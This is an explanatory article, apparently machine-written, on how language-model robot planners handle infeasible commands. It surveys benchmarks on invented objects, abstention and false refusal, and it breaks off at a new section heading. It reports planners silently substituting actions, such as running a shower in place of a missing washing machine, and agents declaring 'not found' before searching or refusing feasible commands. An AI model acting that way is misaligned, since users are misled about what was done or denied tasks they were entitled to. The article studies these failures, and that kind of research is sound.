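# What language-model robot planners do when a command cannot be carried out

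## What makes a command infeasible, and what can a planner do with it?

A household robot that takes commands in ordinary language must turn sentences into movements. Since about 2022, many research groups have done this with a large language model (LLM), a program trained on very large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. The model and the software around it form the robot's planner, which takes in a command and a description of the surroundings and produces steps for the robot. The planner accepts loosely worded requests, but it has trouble with an infeasible command, one that no sequence of the robot's actions can fulfil in the current scene.

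Suppose a user tells a robot to "put the clothes in the washing machine and turn it on" in a home with no washing machine.

### From command to movement

The planner receives the command as text, along with a scene description, which is a list or map of the objects around the robot. *HEAL* (Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), a study of planners that refer to objects missing from the scene, uses a list that gives each object's current state and the states it could take. For example, a pair of trousers is clean now and could also be dirty, folded or grabbed. In some systems, the language model uses the command and the description to write a list of steps. In others, it writes only the goal (clothes inside the washing machine, washing machine on) and a second program works out the steps, as in *AutoGPT+P* (Birr, Pohl and colleagues, 2024), which presents a system for a humanoid robot.

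Each step calls a skill, an action the robot can already perform, such as "pick up", "open" or "switch on". Some planners also weigh each skill by its estimated chance of succeeding at that moment. Control software then executes the skills one after another, and in many systems it reports failures to the language model.

In the example, the scene description lists dirty clothes, a basket, a bathtub and a shower, but not the washing machine mentioned in the command. The language model therefore receives conflicting inputs. Later stages use whatever it writes, so if the goal reads "washing machine: on", they all work with a name that refers to no object in the scene. Chakraborty and colleagues describe a similar case with knives and a missing dishwasher, where the robot might put the knives in an empty cabinet or press buttons on a bare wall.

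### Sources of infeasibility

The simplest obstacle is an absent object, as in the example. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (Yeke, Temirel and colleagues, 2026) sorts the commands that a robot should not simply carry out into eight categories. The category for this case is the missing referent, such as a rubber duck that is not in the scene.

Another home may give the planner the same scene description but have a washing machine in a cellar that the robot has not entered. The command is then feasible, provided that the robot can get there. A scene description includes only what the cameras have captured or somebody has typed in, so a missing entry alone does not show which of the two homes the robot is in.

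The robot may also see the machine but have no skill for turning its dial. Yeke and colleagues assume a robot with only a camera and a gripper, which cannot find out whether an orange smells bad. In other cases the robot has the skill, but the object does not permit the action. Roboticists use the word "affordance" for what an object lets an agent do with it. In an example from Birr and colleagues, a knife affords cutting, grasping and stirring. A cupboard affords storing clothes but not washing them. Size can also make a command infeasible, since a keyboard does not fit in a cup, nor a large duvet in a small drum.

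Finally, the appliance may be present but out of order, or full of somebody else's laundry. A full drum makes the command infeasible only if the robot cannot empty it; otherwise, the plan just needs more steps. Such obstacles often affect one object but not others like it. *FEIJOA* (2026), a system for mobile robots, was tested on a command to fetch a teddy bear when three bears matched and only one was within reach. The software around the language model blocked any move to a spot from which the robot could not reach a bear. The model responded to the block by trying another candidate, and every trial ended at a workable position. However, there were few trials, and if a home's only washing machine were unusable, the model would have no other candidate to try.

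Two more of Yeke and colleagues' categories are borderline cases under the definition. A contradictory command, such as a request to hand over a block without touching it, is infeasible in any scene. But a plan with no steps fulfils a command to turn off a monitor that is already off. They use "false premise" only for this second case, though the phrase usually covers anything untrue that a command takes for granted, such as the presence of a washing machine when there is none.

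A robot may have reasons other than inability for not carrying out a command. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026) summarises a scheme by Briggs and Scheutz in which a robot checks five things in order before adopting a goal: whether it knows how to do the task, whether it is physically able to, whether it is able to right now, whether its social role obliges it to, and whether doing so would violate a norm. The first three concern feasibility. A robot that declines to wash clothes because the user has no right to them is refusing for a different reason.

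A command is ambiguous when the robot could carry it out in several ways and the user has not specified which, as with "put the clothes in the machine" in a home with a washer and a dryer. A command is infeasible when something about the scene or the robot prevents the robot from carrying it out, so wording it more precisely does not make it feasible.

The same command can be feasible for one robot and infeasible for another. *CLARA* (Park, Lim and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone saying "he looks tired, can you help him?" in a room with coffee, a coffee machine, water and bread. For a cooking robot the command is clear, and it should make coffee. A cleaning robot cannot help, and a massage robot may need to ask for details first. A planner therefore needs a list of the robot's skills as well as a list of the objects to judge whether a command is feasible.

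### Possible responses

The table sets out seven things that a planner may do with the washing-machine command.

| Response | What happens in the example | What the user learns |
|---|---|---|
| Invent the object | The plan sends the robot to load and start a washing machine that does not exist | Nothing, until the robot fails |
| Substitute silently | The plan turns on the shower instead | Nothing, until the user hears the water |
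| Declare a substitute | The robot proposes soaking the clothes in the bathtub and waits for an answer | What is missing, and what the robot would do instead |
| Do part of the task | The robot gathers the clothes in the basket and stops | Which part remains undone, if the robot reports it |
| Search further | The robot goes to look in the cellar | Whether a machine turned up, after a delay |
| Ask a person for help | The robot asks where the machine is, or asks someone to take the clothes to a launderette | That the robot cannot go on alone |
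| Decline | The planner produces no steps and reports that it knows of no washing machine | Why nothing is happening |

The first two rows come from real output. Chakraborty and colleagues quote a small model's reasoning that the washing machine "isn't listed in the initial objects, but it's implied", after which the model included it. In another of their cases, the command was to turn on a washing machine, the scene contained a bathroom and a shower, and the model set the goal of switching on the shower. Silent substitution is harder to catch because software that compares the plan with the object list will flag the invented washing machine but not the shower, which exists and can be turned on.

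A planner that declares a substitution, rather than making it silently, gives the user a chance to object. When a user asks for a glass of milk and the robot sees no glass, Birr and colleagues' system proposes a cup. A robot can also offer an alternative when the obstacle is its own strength. In *When Robots Say No* (2025), a study in which people rate the ways a robot might refuse, a supervisor asks a robot to carry a crate above its rated capacity. One possible reply is "I cannot lift this safely, but I can bring a dolly to move it".

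Birr and colleagues' system can also explore the scene, carry out a partial plan or ask a person to do the one step the robot cannot manage, such as opening a milk carton. A planner can also combine responses by searching, reporting the result and asking for help. *OntoPlan* (2026), a planner for buildings with several floors, was told to fetch a skateboard from the living room on floor B, in a building without a skateboard. It replied that it had found none in either living room on that floor and asked whether the skateboard might be somewhere else. The user can correct any part of this reply.

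A search step can make a plan look more cautious than it is. Among the answers in which GPT-5.4, a model from OpenAI, went ahead when it should have held back, Yeke and colleagues found 430 with an invented target and another 287 of a type they label "Search and Act", in which the plan begins by looking for the object and continues as though the search had succeeded. An example is "Find the washing machine, open it, put the clothes in". Unless the plan includes a step for when no washing machine is found, its later steps rely on an invented object, just as they would without the search.

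The best response depends on why the command is infeasible. Looking for the washing machine in the cellar makes sense if the scene description covers only the upper floor, but wastes time if it covers the whole home. If the robot cannot turn the dial, it can ask a person for help. If somebody else's laundry fills the drum, waiting may be enough. Inventing a washing machine or running the shower is wrong in all of these cases.

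### Why the problem is sharper for language models

Robots had planners long before language models. A classical planner is a search algorithm that works on a formal model of the task, which engineers usually write in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). One file defines the kinds of objects and the actions, including the conditions each action requires and the changes it makes. A second file lists the specific objects, the initial state and the goal. The algorithm looks for a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to the goal.

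*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., 2026) uses the standard definition of a planning task as a tuple ⟨*S*, *A*, *γ*, *s*₀, *G*⟩, where *S* is the set of possible states, *A* the set of actions, *s*₀ the initial state and *G* the set of states that satisfy the goal. The function *γ* gives the state that results from taking an action in a state, and is undefined where the action's conditions do not hold. A plan is a sequence of actions. It is valid if, starting from *s*₀, each action can be taken in the state produced by the previous one and the final state is in *G*. A task with no valid plan is unsolvable.

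An infeasible command is an unsolvable task in this sense, provided that the formal model matches the home. Suppose the goal is to have a washing machine running with the clothes inside. If the model contains no washing machine, no action in *A* can load one or switch one on, so the robot cannot reach any state in *G*. A planner that searches every reachable state proves this and stops. The classical planner in *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (2025) therefore returns either a correct plan or a signal that no solution exists.

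A classical planner can't always prove that no plan exists, because a large task can exhaust its time or memory before the search ends. More important for a household, any proof applies only to the formal model, not to the house itself. Classical planners make a closed-world assumption, treating anything missing from the model as nonexistent. Birr and colleagues name this as the main restriction of earlier systems that combined a language model with a classical planner. If the washing machine were in an unexplored cellar, such a planner would report that no plan exists, and the user would get a false refusal.

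A language model instead writes a plan one fragment at a time, each a likely continuation of the text before it. A command to wash clothes makes the usual steps of washing clothes likely, because they occur together in many texts, and they stay likely even when the list of objects earlier in the prompt doesn't include a washing machine. The model doesn't search through the possible plans and find that none works. It writes "This cannot be done" only when training or the prompt has made that continuation likely enough.

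Being good at finding plans is little evidence of being good at recognising that none exists. Language models have become much better at finding plans. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) gave language models 360 new tasks in PDDL. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, the best classical planner in the comparison solved 234, and the older GPT-3.5 solved none. Corrêa and colleagues ran every plan through a separate validator, and they note that language models still don't guarantee that their plans are valid or that they will find a plan when one exists. Their score counts valid plans found, so a model gets no credit for correctly reporting that a task has no plan.

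Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues tested whether models recognise unsolvable tasks. They wrote 50 tasks in plain language and made ten of them unsolvable through small changes, such as removing the only truck in the city where a parcel had to arrive. The instructions told the models how to declare a task unsolvable. Across all models and prompting methods, they did so in 32 of 360 attempts at the unsolvable tasks, or 8.9%. GPT-4o, when prompted to reason step by step first, solved 77.5% of the solvable tasks and recognised three of the ten unsolvable ones. In 1,440 attempts at solvable tasks, a model wrongly claimed only once that no plan existed. When the models acted step by step in a simulated environment, about nine in ten of the unsolvable tasks they failed to recognise ended with the model attempting an action whose preconditions were not met.

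Ten unsolvable tasks is a small sample, and the four models, two from OpenAI and two from Google, were older and not trained for long reasoning. Newer models do better, though unevenly. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on planning with software tools, where removing a necessary tool is the closest equivalent to a robot lacking a skill. GPT-5 refused 75% of the tasks made impossible this way, Gemini 3 Pro 65% and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 16%. When the task lacked necessary information instead, GPT-5 refused 40%. Newer models therefore still have the weakness, but none of these tasks involved a robot or a room, so the results don't show how large it is in a household.

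### Models without a written plan

Some robots have no written plan. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a single network that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs the robot's movements directly. Given the washing-machine command, it starts to move the arm. It produces no text that a person or a program could check for an invented washing machine beforehand. Because it outputs only movement, it also cannot report that the machine is missing, and the closest it can come to declining is to keep still.

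## How often do planners invent the missing object, misuse another or decline?

Researchers can score planners that write out their goals or steps. Chakraborty and colleagues tested twelve language models from 2024 and 2025 on 2,574 prompts in which the command did not match the scene, and counted the objects the models named that were not in the scene. These models worked mainly from typed lists of objects. Yeke and colleagues later gave photographs to six models, most of them newer, and counted how often each declined.

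### Four kinds of mismatch

Chakraborty and colleagues started from an existing benchmark that pairs household commands with scene descriptions from two simulators, VirtualHome and BEHAVIOR. VirtualHome commands name everyday activities, such as writing an email, and the model must work out which objects they involve. BEHAVIOR commands state the goal more directly, such as placing a modem under a table. In both, the model writes only the goal, as a list of object states and relations between objects.

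The researchers altered either the command or the scene description in one of four ways.

| Alteration | Example | Correct output | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distractor added to the command | "Find the basket of clothes past the microwave", with no microwave in the scene | The original goal | 438 |
| Needed object removed from the scene | A command to put books in a carton, with no books in the scene | No plan | 1,260 |
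| Scene objects renamed with synonyms | The command mentions a bucket and the scene lists a pail | The original goal, in the scene's words | 438 |
| Whole scene replaced | A command to put soap in the washing machine, in a scene with only a table and a plate | No plan | 438 |

Only the removed objects and the replaced scenes are meant to make a command infeasible. Distractors and synonyms test whether a model keeps to the scene description when a good goal still exists.

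### CHAIR and POPE

The study counts invented objects with two measures that come from research on image captions. Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance (CHAIR) is the share of invented objects among all the objects in the model's output:

CHAIR = invented objects mentioned ÷ all objects mentioned

Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation (POPE) starts from a list of objects that the researchers know to be absent. For each of them, a yes-or-no question asks whether the output mentions it:

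POPE = absent objects mentioned ÷ absent objects asked about

Suppose the command is to put soap and trousers in the washing machine and turn it on, but the replaced scene contains only a table, a plate, a cupboard and a chair. The model writes this goal: washing machine on, trousers inside washing machine, plate on table. Two of the four objects in the goal are invented, so CHAIR is 2/4, or 50%. The goal includes two of the three missing objects (soap, trousers and washing machine), so POPE is 2/3, or 67%. If the model also adds a closed cupboard and a clean chair to the goal, CHAIR falls to 2/6, or 33%, while POPE stays at 67%, because the invented objects are the same. Chakraborty and colleagues report POPE because long outputs lower CHAIR in this way.

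Neither measure gives the share of commands on which a model invents something. A CHAIR score of 36% could mean that a model fills about a third of its goals entirely with invented objects, or that it adds one or two invented objects to every goal.

CHAIR also measures invented states. One model gave a chair the state "arranged", although the scene description allowed only clean, free, grabbed and occupied. Invented states were much rarer than invented objects, peaking at 15.0% in VirtualHome.

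### Rates of invention

The table gives CHAIR scores for objects in VirtualHome as percentages. The two DeepSeek-R1 entries are small Llama and Qwen models that DeepSeek trained further on the output of its reasoning model R1.

| Model | Unaltered | Distractor | Object removed | Synonyms | Scene replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 3.7 | 25.6 | 20.4 | 17.0 | 38.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Llama 8B | 19.7 | 48.6 | 37.6 | 40.2 | 57.1 |
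| Gemma 2 9B | 4.4 | 27.1 | 31.7 | 16.2 | 52.6 |
| Qwen 14B | 3.6 | 26.4 | 36.6 | 13.1 | 50.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Qwen 14B | 5.6 | 28.2 | 33.4 | 14.6 | 56.5 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.6 | 6.3 | 21.1 | 14.3 | 48.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.5 | 12.8 | 22.8 | 8.0 | 37.6 |
| Mistral Large | 1.6 | 14.0 | 21.1 | 15.2 | 47.1 |
| GPT-4o | 1.0 | 2.9 | 7.6 | 22.6 | 36.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.1 | 2.2 | 16.6 | 31.0 | 14.4 |
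| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.2 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with thinking | 0.5 | 0.6 | 22.4 | 5.7 | 36.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, without thinking | 1.3 | 2.1 | 14.4 | 12.7 | 18.4 |

On unaltered prompts, all but one of the models stay below 6%. Replacing the scene raises the rate most for every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the mismatch is most obvious in these cases because the scene contains nothing the task needs. POPE rates are higher still. When the scene was replaced, ten of the twelve models mentioned at least 60% of the missing objects. The exceptions were Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 40.1% and Gemini 2.0 Flash at 20.1%.

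Models invent some missing objects more often than others. When both the soap and the washing machine were missing from the scene, models tended to invent the washing machine and leave out the soap. Chakraborty and colleagues attribute this to co-occurrence, the tendency of certain words to appear together in a model's training text. In another case, the command mentioned "the books", but the scene had none, and the model wrote a goal for two of them, "book.n.01_1" and "book.n.01_2". Real objects in the scene description have labels in the same format, so someone who reads only the goal can't tell an invented book from a listed one.

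Rates in BEHAVIOR were mostly lower. With one object removed, they ranged from 1.0% to 10.8%. With the scene replaced, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash invented nothing, while GPT-4o reached 31.9% and Gemma 2 9B reached 73.1%. POPE for the same prompts never exceeded 26%. CHAIR can be much higher than POPE when a model leaves most goals empty and fills the rest with invented objects, because an empty goal adds nothing to CHAIR's denominator. The researchers attribute the gap between the simulators to the commands. A model has to supply the objects and steps for "Write an email", but not for an instruction to put one named thing under another.

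### Thinking and invented objects

Gemini 2.5 Flash can run with or without "thinking", the intermediate reasoning that some models write out before they answer. When no correct goal existed, thinking raised its rate of invention from 18.4% to 36.0% in replaced scenes and from 14.4% to 22.4% after one object was removed. For feasible commands, thinking lowered the rate from 2.1% to 0.6% with distractors and from 12.7% to 5.7% with synonyms.

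The two DeepSeek-R1 models also invented more objects in replaced scenes than the Llama and Qwen models listed beside them. However, the Llama version of DeepSeek-R1 is weak evidence about the effect of thinking, because it invented 19.7% of its objects even on unaltered prompts, so it already had trouble using the object list without a mismatch.

The models' reasoning shows how a missing object gets into a goal. One command was to find the TV remote, sit on the sofa, switch on the TV and change the channel, in a scene with a coffee maker, a coffee filter and ground coffee. The Llama version wrote that it could not include the TV because it was not listed. It then wrote "I'm not sure" and set the TV to "on", assuming that the TV was part of the scene. The Qwen version did not address whether there was a TV and concluded that it was "probably on since the user wants to change the channel".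 When the command was to turn on a light and read a book, in a scene with a computer, a chair and a keyboard, the Qwen version wrote that the light wasn't listed and then "maybe I need to add it".

In two of these three cases, the model's written reasoning identified the mismatch, then justified going ahead by treating the command itself as evidence that the object must exist. A handful of published traces from two small models cannot show how common this pattern is, and a model's written reasoning may not match the computation that produced its answer.

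### Declining, and misuse of what is there

A goal without invented objects may still be wrong. Among the VirtualHome outputs in which five larger models invented no objects, Chakraborty and colleagues counted how many were refusals or empty goals, the correct responses to these prompts.

| Model | Declined, object removed (%) | Declined, scene replaced (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 2.65 | 17.33 |
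| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.10 | 18.99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.09 | 43.30 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5.68 | 66.44 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 20.04 | 73.71 |

These percentages exclude every output that contained an invented object, so each model declined a smaller share of all commands. For instance, if 60 of 100 outputs contained an invented object, a rate of 43% among the other 40 would mean about 17 declined commands. The published tables omit the number of outputs with invented objects, so readers cannot calculate an overall rate of declining from them.

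The results give an idea of how often models misuse other objects. When the researchers replace the scene, none of the objects the task needs remain, so a goal that uses only listed objects must use unrelated ones. Outputs that invent no objects make up 26% of the total for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 34% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 57% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and more than 80% for Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Large. The shower that ran in place of the washing machine is one example of such misuse. In another, a model told to wax the dust off a vehicle found a bed and a door in the scene and set the goal that neither should be dusty.

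In the strangest example, the command was to pick up the cat and stroke it, and the scene contained a washing machine and a pair of trousers. The model wrote "There is no cat in the environment", added that it could not fulfil the goal, and wrote that it would pick up clothes instead. The goal it produced set the trousers to "grabbed". The model declared the substitution in its text, but the programs that run next work from the goal. The robot would therefore reach for the trousers at once, and the user would hear about the missing cat only if the software was built to pass on the model's remarks.

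Gemini 2.0 Flash was the only model in the study that refused in words. When told to turn on a light in a scene with a table, a cupboard and a plate, it said it could not because it had no information about a light. When asked to pick up a phone, it explained that the phone was not on the list and returned an empty goal. The other models that declined left the goal empty without comment. A household robot with such a planner would stand still and give no reason, so its user could not tell whether the requested object was missing or the robot was broken.

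### What the scores count as a fault

The headline rates combine harmless errors with more serious ones. One distractor prompt told the robot to place books on a shelf without bumping into the printer, but there was no printer. The model included not touching the printer in its goal. CHAIR and POPE both count this as an invented object, although avoiding a nonexistent printer does no harm. In another case, the researchers added a refrigerator to a laundry command, and it appeared in the goal, which would send a robot looking for it.

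Synonyms raise a similar doubt. In the bucket example, the model wrote that the detergent should be in the "pail" and the "bucket" next to the basin. It had matched the two words correctly but then used both. Software that looks objects up by their exact names would fail on the second phrase, but the slip doesn't show that the model planned around a missing object. The rates in the synonym column, 31.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 22.6% for GPT-4o, are therefore weak evidence about infeasible commands, and an average over all four alterations would be hard to interpret.

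The researchers chose which objects to remove at random from those in the reference goal, and they treat an empty goal as the right answer every time. That is fair if the washing machine is missing, but if only the soap is missing, the robot could still load and start the machine, and many users would want it to, or at least want to hear about that option. After a removal, 80 to 97% of the outputs that invented nothing also did not decline. Some of these may be reasonable partial plans, so the scenes with replaced objects give a more reliable figure.

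The study scored written goals without running them on a robot or in a simulator, so it does not show how many of the bad goals a later program would have caught. The goals were often poor even without a mismatch. On unaltered prompts, the best model reached an F1 score of about 43%, counting only outputs with nothing invented. F1 combines the share of the written goals that are correct with the share of the correct goals that the model wrote. Distractors hardly changed this score and synonyms lowered it somewhat, so part of the weakness is in turning any command into a goal.

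A smaller experiment compared ways of presenting the scene. Three vision-language models, which take images as well as text, received distractor prompts with a picture of the scene, a typed list of its objects, or both. Qwen-VL 7B mentioned 31.8% of the absent objects with the picture alone, 30.3% with the list alone and 24.4% with both. The other two models' rates fell in the same order. These commands were all feasible, so the result may not apply to commands that require a missing object, such as a washing machine. Telling models afterwards which objects they had invented also lowered the rates, but many invented objects remained in replaced scenes.

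The surrounding software may matter as much as the model. In *OntoPlan*, GPT-4o looks up objects with a search tool, and a classical planner works out the steps. When requests were infeasible, the system asked questions or reported that information was missing. It was given only ten such requests, and *OntoPlan* presents them as a diagnosis of behaviour, without statistical claims.

### Newer models and photographs

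Yeke and colleagues took 1,250 photographs of indoor scenes from five robotics datasets. They used a vision-language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to list the objects in each photograph with their size, state and location, along with some objects that were clearly absent. They then used fixed rules to find reasons to abstain in these lists, such as an object too large for a container, and 171 sentence templates to turn those reasons into 6,069 instructions. Each tested model received a photograph and an instruction, and described what it would do as the robot. GPT-5.4 Mini classified each answer as a plan to act or an abstention, and its labels matched those of human judges on 97.5% of 200 answers.

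Almost half of the instructions are ambiguous, depend on the user's taste, or are already satisfied, so they are not infeasible in the strict sense. The table includes them only in the last column. The column for all infeasible instructions is the sum of the published counts for the four categories before it.

| Model | Object missing (1,250) | Object does not fit (50) | Capability missing (1,067) | Contradictory (837) | All infeasible (3,204) | Whole benchmark (6,069) |
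|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.2% | 26.0% | 44.8% | 36.3% | 54.2% | 39.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59.4% | 4.0% | 17.9% | 26.5% | 36.1% | 26.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 47.7% | 8.0% | 7.2% | 28.6% | 28.6% | 18.8% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 | 31.7% | 6.0% | 19.6% | 16.6% | 23.3% | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 10.4% | 2.0% | 8.5% | 29.0% | 14.5% | 12.9% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 23.2% | 10.0% | 9.5% | 5.4% | 13.8% | 9.2% |

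Models abstained far more often when an object was missing than when it was ambiguous, in which case they abstained 2.6% of the time on average. Even so, GPT-5.4 produced a plan for 1,120 of the 1,250 instructions about something that was not in the picture. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, which Google built for robots, did worse than Google's general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Flash in every category except commands about the user's tastes. Size made little difference within the GPT-5.4 family, where the full model abstained on 12.9% of all instructions, Mini on 14.2% and Nano, the smallest, on 12.5%.

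More reasoning again went with more inventions or fewer abstentions. GPT-5.4 Mini abstained on 12.7% of the missing-object instructions with no reasoning, 9.4% at the low setting, 7.0% at medium and 4.6% at high. The Gemini 2.5 Flash result fits the same pattern, though it comes from a different model family, with a different kind of scene description and a different scoring method. Yeke and colleagues suggest that the additional text gives a model room to build a plausible workaround, but their experiment doesn't test that explanation. The pattern didn't hold for instructions that needed a missing capability, where abstentions rose from 25.6% without reasoning to 40.9% at the low setting before falling back to 24.7%.

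The researchers had GPT-5.4 Mini describe each of the 5,289 wrong answers GPT-5.4 gave when it went ahead, and sort the descriptions into groups. Besides the 430 invented targets (8%), it found 90 answers in which GPT-5.4 used a look-alike, such as a toy apple handed over in place of an apple. In 105 others, GPT-5.4 invented a use for something in view, for instance by treating a bowl as a candle and a nearby can as the source of matches. A larger group of 702 answers named a target with more certainty than the photograph justified. These groups overlap in meaning, and the published counts don't separate missing objects from other kinds of instruction, so they don't show how often GPT-5.4 invents or substitutes when an object is missing.

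### How much the low rates prove

The basic prompt in this benchmark was an instruction to respond with what the model would do to complete the task, and it did not mention that the robot could decline. When the researchers listed grounds for abstaining in the prompt, the abstention rates of GPT-5.4 Mini and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 rose from below 20% to around 90%. The rates in the table therefore describe default behaviour, not the limit of the models' ability.

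The absent objects probably made the test easier than a real home would. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was asked for objects that would be surprising in the scene, like a rubber duck among tools. People at home are more likely to ask for something that could well be there, such as the missing washing machine in the laundry commands of Chakraborty and colleagues, which models kept inventing.

The judge's rules also affect the count. An answer that begins by scanning the area for a mug counts as abstaining if it leaves the task open, but as acting if it goes on to say that the robot will pick up the mug once found. Refusing, asking a question and offering to do something else all count as abstaining. *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) proposes a decision rule for robots that treats refusing and asking separately. For an infeasible instruction, it assigns a penalty of 0 to refusing and 1 to asking, while for an ambiguous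 instruction it assigns 0 to asking and 3 to refusing. These values are a stated preference, and another operator could choose others, but they show that a robot can abstain and still give the wrong response, which a single pooled rate does not capture.

The benchmark contains no instruction that the robot should simply carry out, so a planner that declined everything would score 100%, and the study cannot measure false refusals.

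### Robots that answer questions

Research on embodied question answering does measure them. In this task a robot, usually a simulated one, answers questions about a home from what its camera has recorded or from what it sees while exploring. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know*", first asked 50 people to write questions about videos of indoor scenes. Of the 500 questions, 32.4% lacked something the robot would need to answer them. This is one of the few estimates of how often people ask a robot for something it cannot do, though the questions came from survey volunteers, most of whom had no reason to check what they wrote.

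The researchers then collected 1,636 questions that a robot should not answer and paired them with 1,636 that it could answer. One group of unanswerable questions has a false premise, such as "What material is the teddy bear on the bed?" when there is no teddy bear on the bed. GPT-4o graded the answers, and its scores had a correlation of 0.88 with human scores on a sample of 300.

| Model | Abstained, false premise (%) | Abstained, all unanswerable questions (%) |
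|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.88 | 1.04 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 10.00 | 28.61 |
| GPT-4o | 10.88 | 32.09 |
| GPT-5 | 13.24 | 22.19 |
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 14.41 | 27.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.71 | 42.79 |
| Humans | 94.19 | 91.17 |

Questions with false premises were easy for people but hard for the models, which abstained on about 15% of them on average. Only questions of taste and questions that could refer to several objects had lower averages. The best models did much better on questions the scene gave no information about, such as who had put a vase on the table. Gemini 2.5 Pro abstained on 86.3% of these. A question about the teddy bear's material, by contrast, suggests possible answers, and the models gave them. Like a command that names a missing object, such a question has a false premise, but no robot has to act on the answer. The rates therefore show that the weakness extends beyond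 planning, but they don't measure how it affects plans.

Wu and colleagues added a general instruction about abstaining to the prompt of Qwen2.5-VL 7B. The model then abstained on 75.9% of the unanswerable questions, up from 28.6%, but the share of its abstentions that were justified fell from 76.9% to 56.8%. Because half of the questions have answers, these figures imply that it refused about 58% of the answerable ones, up from 9%. Its overall accuracy in telling the two kinds apart went from 60.0% to 59.1%. A system that explores the home before answering abstained on practically everything when given a more detailed instruction.

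Thinking had less effect here than on invented objects. For the largest Qwen3-VL model, the version trained to think abstained on 21.7% of the unanswerable questions and the ordinary version on 31.3%. The smallest model abstained slightly more often with thinking, and Gemini 2.5 Pro barely changed. The large thinking model also refused fewer answerable questions, which suggests that it was more inclined to answer in general.

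After training on examples, Qwen2.5-VL 7B abstained on 83.3% of the unanswerable questions, and 89.1% of its abstentions were justified. But it had learned to rely on wording, which differed between the answerable and unanswerable questions, and it gave the same response to a question in every scene, whether or not the object was there. Its results stayed almost the same when the researchers replaced the images with random ones, and a simple classifier given only the text of the questions did about as well.

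For their robot benchmark, Yeke and colleagues generate each category of instruction from its own templates, and they warn that future models may learn to recognise the templates' surface patterns. The older study avoids this problem by removing objects or replacing the scene while keeping the command word for word the same, so a model can pass only by comparing the command with the scene.

There is some evidence that robots that have to act sometimes refuse commands they could carry out. Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) observed in *VLN-NF* that navigation agents with an added "not found" answer can give it before they have searched the room. *A Persian Vision-Language-Action Dataset and Benchmark for Ambiguity- and Infeasibility-Aware Instruction-to-Plan Grounding* (2026) examines the twelve worst-scoring cases of one planner. In three of them, the planner ignored a physical obstacle and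 went ahead. In two, it declared a feasible instruction impossible, once because it could not decide which of two objects the user meant. Because the cases were chosen for their low scores, they don't show how often the planner makes either error.

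## What do planners do when the robot lacks the skill?

Even when the washing machine is there, the robot may have no skill for turning its dial. Many planners handle this by limiting the language model to a list of the robot's skills. Every step in the plan then uses a skill the robot has, but the plan as a whole may not accomplish what the user asked for. If the list has no option for reporting failure, the planner can only stop or pick another skill. Two designs from 2022 show how a planner ends up improvising when it is given an impossible command.

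### The nearest permitted action

Huang, Abbeel and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners*, asked GPT-3 and Codex, two early OpenAI models, for plans in the VirtualHome simulator. The models often wrote sensible steps that the simulator could not run, such as "open TV" where it expected "switch on TV". The simulator accepted 47,522 different steps, each combining one of 42 actions with suitable objects. The researchers therefore added a procedure that replaces each step the model writes with one from this list:

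1. The language model proposes several phrasings of the next step.
2. A second, smaller language model turns each phrasing and each permitted step into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
3. The software scores every pairing of a phrasing with a permitted step and picks the permitted step in the best pair.
4. The software adds that step to the prompt, and the language model continues from there.

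The score for a phrasing *â* and a permitted step *a* is

score = C(f(*â*), f(*a*)) + β · P(*â*)

where f gives the vector, C is the cosine similarity of two vectors (higher when they point in more similar directions), P is the average log-probability that the language model assigns to its own phrasing, and β is a weight.

Some permitted step always has the highest score, however poor the match. With "open TV", the procedure corrects the wording, but when the robot has no equivalent action, it picks one that merely sounds similar. The prompt then contains the replacement instead of the original step, so the language model generates the remaining steps as if the replacement were its own output.

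Huang and colleagues included a safeguard that ends the plan if the best score falls below a threshold, instead of accepting a bad match. This is a crude way of declining the command, because the plan may stop halfway and the user gets no explanation.

Ten people judged whether the resulting plans would complete 88 household tasks. With Codex, the share of plans the simulator could run rose from 18% to 79%, while the share judged correct fell from 65% to 55%. With the largest GPT-3 model, the share the simulator could run rose from 8% to 73%, while the share judged correct fell from 78% to 66%. The judges disagreed enough to leave the size of each drop uncertain, but the share judged correct fell with both models.

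The researchers found two main causes for the loss. The procedure handled compound steps badly, such as brushing teeth with a toothbrush and toothpaste, and it ended some plans too early, partly because the simulator lacked an action or object that the task needed. Even when people wrote plans with the same limited set of actions, the judges accepted only 70% of them. For "ordering pizza", the researchers suggest that the closest a person could get might be to walk to a computer, switch it on and type on the keyboard. Those steps resemble ordering a pizza but don't place an order. The planner's prompt includes a human-written plan for a similar task as an example, so the planner may copy this kind of imitation.

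### SayCan and the onion

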